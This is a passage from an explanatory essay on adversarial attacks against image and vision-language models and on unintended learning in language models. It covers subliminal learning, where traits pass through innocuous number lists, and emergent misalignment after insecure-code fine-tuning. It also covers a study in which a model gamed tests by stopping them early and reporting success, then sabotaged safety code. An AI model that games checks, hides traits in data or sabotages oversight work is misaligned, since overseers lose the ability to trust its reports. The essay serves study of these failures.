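Scale alone has done much less against changes computed for a particular network. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures. It classified 76.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, but its accuracy fell to 0% with changes of up to 4/255.

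They then trained a similar but larger model, ΔCLIP, on about a billion pictures, with attacks included from the start. It scored 74.8% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 60.0% under the same attack. This is strong evidence that the resistance comes from the attacks in training and not just from the size of the collection. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, which is encouraging, though the comparison favours ΔCLIP because it is larger and had more data. On an especially difficult set of photographs, ΔCLIP scored 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for OpenAI's model. Another ordinary CLIP model scored 46.5% there, so the gap may come from the choice of training pictures rather than the adversarial training.

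Networks like CLIP also supply the visual part of many vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, with 4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Changing each value by 0.002 to 0.005, which is about half a brightness step to just over one, made the models' descriptions of pictures worse. The largest two have about 300 times as many parameters as Google's retinopathy network, so networks of this size can still be attacked.

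The study did not compare small and large versions of the same model, and the leading commercial models of 2026 are probably much larger than these three. The makers of those commercial models don't publish the parameters, so outsiders can't test them with the same full-access attacks. A failed attack without full access would be weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack with it, since the attacker might have lacked a good substitute model.

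### Average errors and worst-case errors

The results for large models look contradictory only if we treat robustness as a single quantity. For a photograph x with the right answer y, the average error is

the probability that f(x + δ) ≠ y, for a change δ drawn at random

while the worst-case error is

1 if any allowed δ makes f(x + δ) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a network is wrong for one in a million of the allowed changes to a photograph. A test with 1,000 random changes would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a mistake, so the network would look almost perfect. But an attacker who follows the gradient may find a mistake in 20 steps. The worst-case error for that photograph is 1 because at least one allowed change fools the network. More training could make the mistakes a thousand times rarer, and the worst-case error would still be 1. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, even a huge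 drop in the error rate allows only a modest increase in the distance to the nearest mistake.

The large and varied training set of OpenAI's CLIP model prepared it well for unfamiliar pictures, but not for pictures that someone had altered on purpose. CLIP scored 89.1% on ImageNet objects in unusual styles, such as drawings, and 0% on the same collection under attack. Similarly, photographs from more clinics and cameras could make a retinopathy network more reliable when a hospital buys new equipment, but still leave it vulnerable to anyone who can compute a perturbation.

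## Do language models also learn things nobody intended to teach?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. The network takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as image classifiers, computed from the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the correct next token.

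The result is a network that can continue almost any document. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. The model usually learns first from examples of good responses, and then from people's preferences between responses (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *An Emergent Mirage*).

A cheap way to fine-tune is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original table of weights W alone and adds a correction:

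W + (α/r) · B · A

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, the rank r is their width, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights and a rank of 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

The loss does not limit what a model can learn from its examples. In 2025, two studies found that fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects the examples never mention.

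### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the stranger result in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their main experiment went as follows.

1. They instructed a language model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
3. They took a fresh copy of the original model, the student, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of these answers. The student never saw the instruction.
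4. They asked the student, in many different wordings, for its favourite animal.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Numbers from a model without the instruction didn't have this effect. The team also asked other language models to check the lists for traces of owls, and they found none, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. Shuffling the numbers within each answer eliminated the effect.

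The instruction must have changed the numbers somehow, or the student could not have learned from them. Suppose it raises the probability of one number from 1% to 1.1%. Nobody could see this in a single list. But 10,000 lists of ten numbers should contain that number about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, and that difference is about three times the typical random variation. Many such shifts can add up to a clear signal, as thousands of faint clues can in a photograph.

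Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, showed that the original model can recover the instruction from the numbers. They proved that, for unfiltered data, no other instruction gives a lower expected loss than the one the teacher received, so they searched for the instruction that made the numbers most probable. They first optimized a set of adjustable values inside the model, then had the model turn those values into a sentence. The sentence named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When they instead had GPT-5.4-mini propose instructions and told it how well each one fitted the numbers, it named the animal in none of 20 runs.

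### Why the starting point matters

The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same original model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simple version takes a few lines. Let θ be the shared starting parameters and θ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is small. For any input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(x) · Δ, where J(x) is the table of rates at which each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, its parameters change by

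η · J(x)ᵀ · J(x) · Δ

where η is the learning rate and ᵀ means that the rows and columns of the table change places. To find how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

η · |J(x) · Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If Δ came from a small gradient step towards some trait, the student's step also moves it towards that trait or leaves it where it was. This holds for any input x, including noise. If the student started from different parameters, the difference between the outputs would mostly reflect the two starting points, and the argument would fail.

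This covers a single small step, and real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied longer training using a handwritten-digit experiment that Cloud and colleagues had designed. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three meaningless spare ones. The teacher learns to read digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same initial parameters as the teacher, sees only images of random noise, and learns to copy the teacher's three spare outputs.

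Over 100 runs, the students then read real digits with an average accuracy of 55.28%, compared with 10% for guessing, although they had never trained on a digit or a digit label. The directions that improved copying and digit reading were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the overlap was positive in 78% of the steps, and its effect accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from every step, the students copied the spare outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%. Because the researchers changed only this part of the step, the experiment is good evidence that the overlap caused the students to learn to read digits.

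The teacher also has to stay close to the starting point. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) trained teachers with larger and larger steps. One teacher moved far from that point but still classified 94.8% of digits correctly. Its spare outputs held nearly as much information about the digits as before, but its students did no better than guessing.

Something similar could happen in eye screening if a company trained a new network to copy an old one and both had started from the same parameters. The new network might pick up the old one's reliance on a camera even if the company left out every photograph from that camera. Nobody has tested this, and the digit networks are tiny, so the effect may not carry over.

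### How far the comparison with pictures goes

The experiment resembles the one in which networks learned to recognise real cats from pictures with apparently wrong labels. In both, one network produced training data that looked useless to people, but a second network still learned something specific from it.

But the image networks learned something true about cats, which researchers could check on ordinary photographs, and networks with other designs could learn it too. A preference for owls is a fact about the teacher. If owls were linked to certain numbers in the world, as a faint texture may be linked to cats, any capable model should be able to find the link.

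Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link is meaningful or an accident of the model's weights. If it is meaningful, a model told to love cats might produce more nines because cats proverbially have nine lives. The researchers added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links but create new accidental ones. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which favours accidental links. Such links are closer to superposition than to real patterns in the data.

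Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note from November. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers with an ordinary program. For each number, they used gradients to predict whether training on it would push a small model towards or away from answering "elephant". Then they fine-tuned the model on the same lists but excluded from the loss the 27% of numbers predicted to push hardest away from "elephant". The share of "elephant" answers rose from 17% to 80%. Excluding the numbers predicted to push hardest towards "elephant" reduced the share to almost zero, and excluding random ones made little difference.

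These numbers can't have contained any information about elephants until the researchers added it by choosing which ones to leave out, much as the half-trained network in Wallace's experiment put information into the labels it assigned. The useful numbers also differed between models, and even between copies of one model trained from different random seeds.

But some hidden signals do pass between unrelated models. Hu and colleagues used an existing method to pick the 25,000 pairs of responses, out of 740,000, that best agreed with an instruction to flatter the user. The selected pairs looked unrelated to flattery, but training on them made both the model that selected them and four unrelated models more flattering. Different models represent the meanings of ordinary sentences in similar ways, so this case may resemble the relabelled pictures more than the number lists do.

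### An effect that comes and goes

Several teams have reproduced subliminal learning, but it is much less reliable in models with public weights than in those that Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, which differed from animal to animal, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights.

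It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The model was Qwen2.5, whose default system prompt identifies it as Qwen. The table shows how often students of a teacher model with a preference for wolves named the wolf, at a rank of 32. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
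| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student had apparently attached the preference to words that appeared throughout its training. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", the effect disappeared or became much weaker.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activations in a fairly constant direction, and that adding this shift without the instruction has much the same effect. A student trained on the teacher's numbers develops a similar shift. Removing the shift eliminated more than half of the student's preference, so it explains much of the preference but not all of it. The shift also helps predict which preferences are passed on. For four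 of the sixteen animals tested, adding the shift never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences reached the student.

Blank and colleagues got the effect only with Adam and similar optimisers. With plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed the faint signal. Another group has reported success with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result. Plain gradient descent does work in the small digit networks, so the theorem does not apply straightforwardly to language models.

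"Artifact" may still be too strong a word. Students based on Llama 3 models showed hardly any effect in Hu and colleagues' standard set-up, although the teacher's instruction was recoverable from the numbers. When the team added sixteen random tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into numbers, the preference appeared in these students too. The training method therefore determined whether the students picked up the signal in the data.

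A student can also pick up a broader trait than its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the probability of 30 possible answers at a time. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The teacher's preferred answer still gained the most in about a quarter of cases, compared with one in thirty expected by chance.

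### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the models eight questions that had nothing to do with code. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. Before the fine-tuning, it had given no such answers to these questions.

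The most informative control used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become hostile. The hostility therefore depended on the model giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it, and not on the code alone.

One explanation is that the original examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "harm the user". Learning either rule lowers the loss, and the data doesn't distinguish between them, as in underspecification. The examples with legitimate requests don't support the second rule. This explains why a model could learn the broad rule, but not why it would learn that rule instead of the narrow one.

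Other researchers soon found the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Some argued that all these models acquire a malicious "persona", or that their internal activations shift in a common direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that a similar direction does not show whether the same parts of each network are responsible.

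Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute both ideas in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal values to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the centre of the training questions. After fine-tuning, questions nearer the centre tended to get more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. A model simply told to be evil showed no such pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does not switch the whole model to an evil persona.

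They also compared training data with the same content written as advice and as code. Harmful answers were 52.5% less common on average with the code format. Only some kinds of data shared a common direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it give more harmful answers.

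The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the score of a single answer, because the researchers sorted the questions by distance, averaged the scores within groups of up to twenty, and reported the result from the layer of the network where the relationship was strongest. The harmfulness scores came from another language model, whose scores agreed only moderately with a person's (a correlation of 0.60). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal values before fine-tuning could predict its scores afterwards, and that the harm was broad but uneven. Distance explains where the harm spreads, but not why harmful advice on one subject leads to harmful advice on another.

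Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect with risky financial advice and then tried to reverse it. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model, and training it on risky advice again no longer made it harmful. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and this difference, which nobody had meant to teach, had distorted the result. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, training on risky advice made the cured model harmful again.

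### From cheating to sabotage

Researchers made up the examples for both studies. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They trained a model on programming tasks from the company's own training, in which a program scores each answer. Some tasks had loopholes that let a model, for instance, make the tests stop early and report success without solving the problem. The researchers first gave the model documents describing such tricks, and it learned to use them.

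As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made its conversational answers harmless, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mainly affects answers to questions close to the training examples.

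The remedy was similar to the legitimate-purpose control. When the researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it cheated as much as before, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away. The researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and taught the model how to exploit them, so the 12% is not an estimate for the models that companies release. Rao and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which cheating on harmless tasks also led to wider misbehaviour, so the result does not depend entirely on Anthropic's set-up.

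### What the two kinds of network have in common

Language models have adversarial examples too, since attackers can find text that makes them give answers their developers tried to prevent. In subliminal learning and emergent misalignment, training has changed the model, so even normal questions can produce unintended answers.

The case for a shared mechanism is stronger for subliminal learning. In an attack on an image network, thousands of tiny changes to the pixels push the output in the same direction. In the digit experiment, many tiny changes to the parameters added up in the same way. This doesn't show that the same overlaps between features cause both effects, but researchers could test that in the small networks where they can already control superposition. If overlap causes both, networks with more of it should be easier to attack and should also pass on more traits through noise.

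The evidence so far shows only that emergent misalignment resembles the failures of image networks. A network that has seen water birds only on water can learn the bird or the background. Similarly, a model that has seen only unrequested security flaws can learn about code or about harming users. Changing the examples so that the two no longer always occur together works in both cases. Language models may also have an internal feature that plays the same role as the background. Rao and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found a "toxic persona" feature, which controlled the harmful answers across several models and training set-ups. But Li and colleagues doubt that explanations of this kind hold beyond the data they came from, and finding a feature in language models does not show that image networks fail by the same mechanism.
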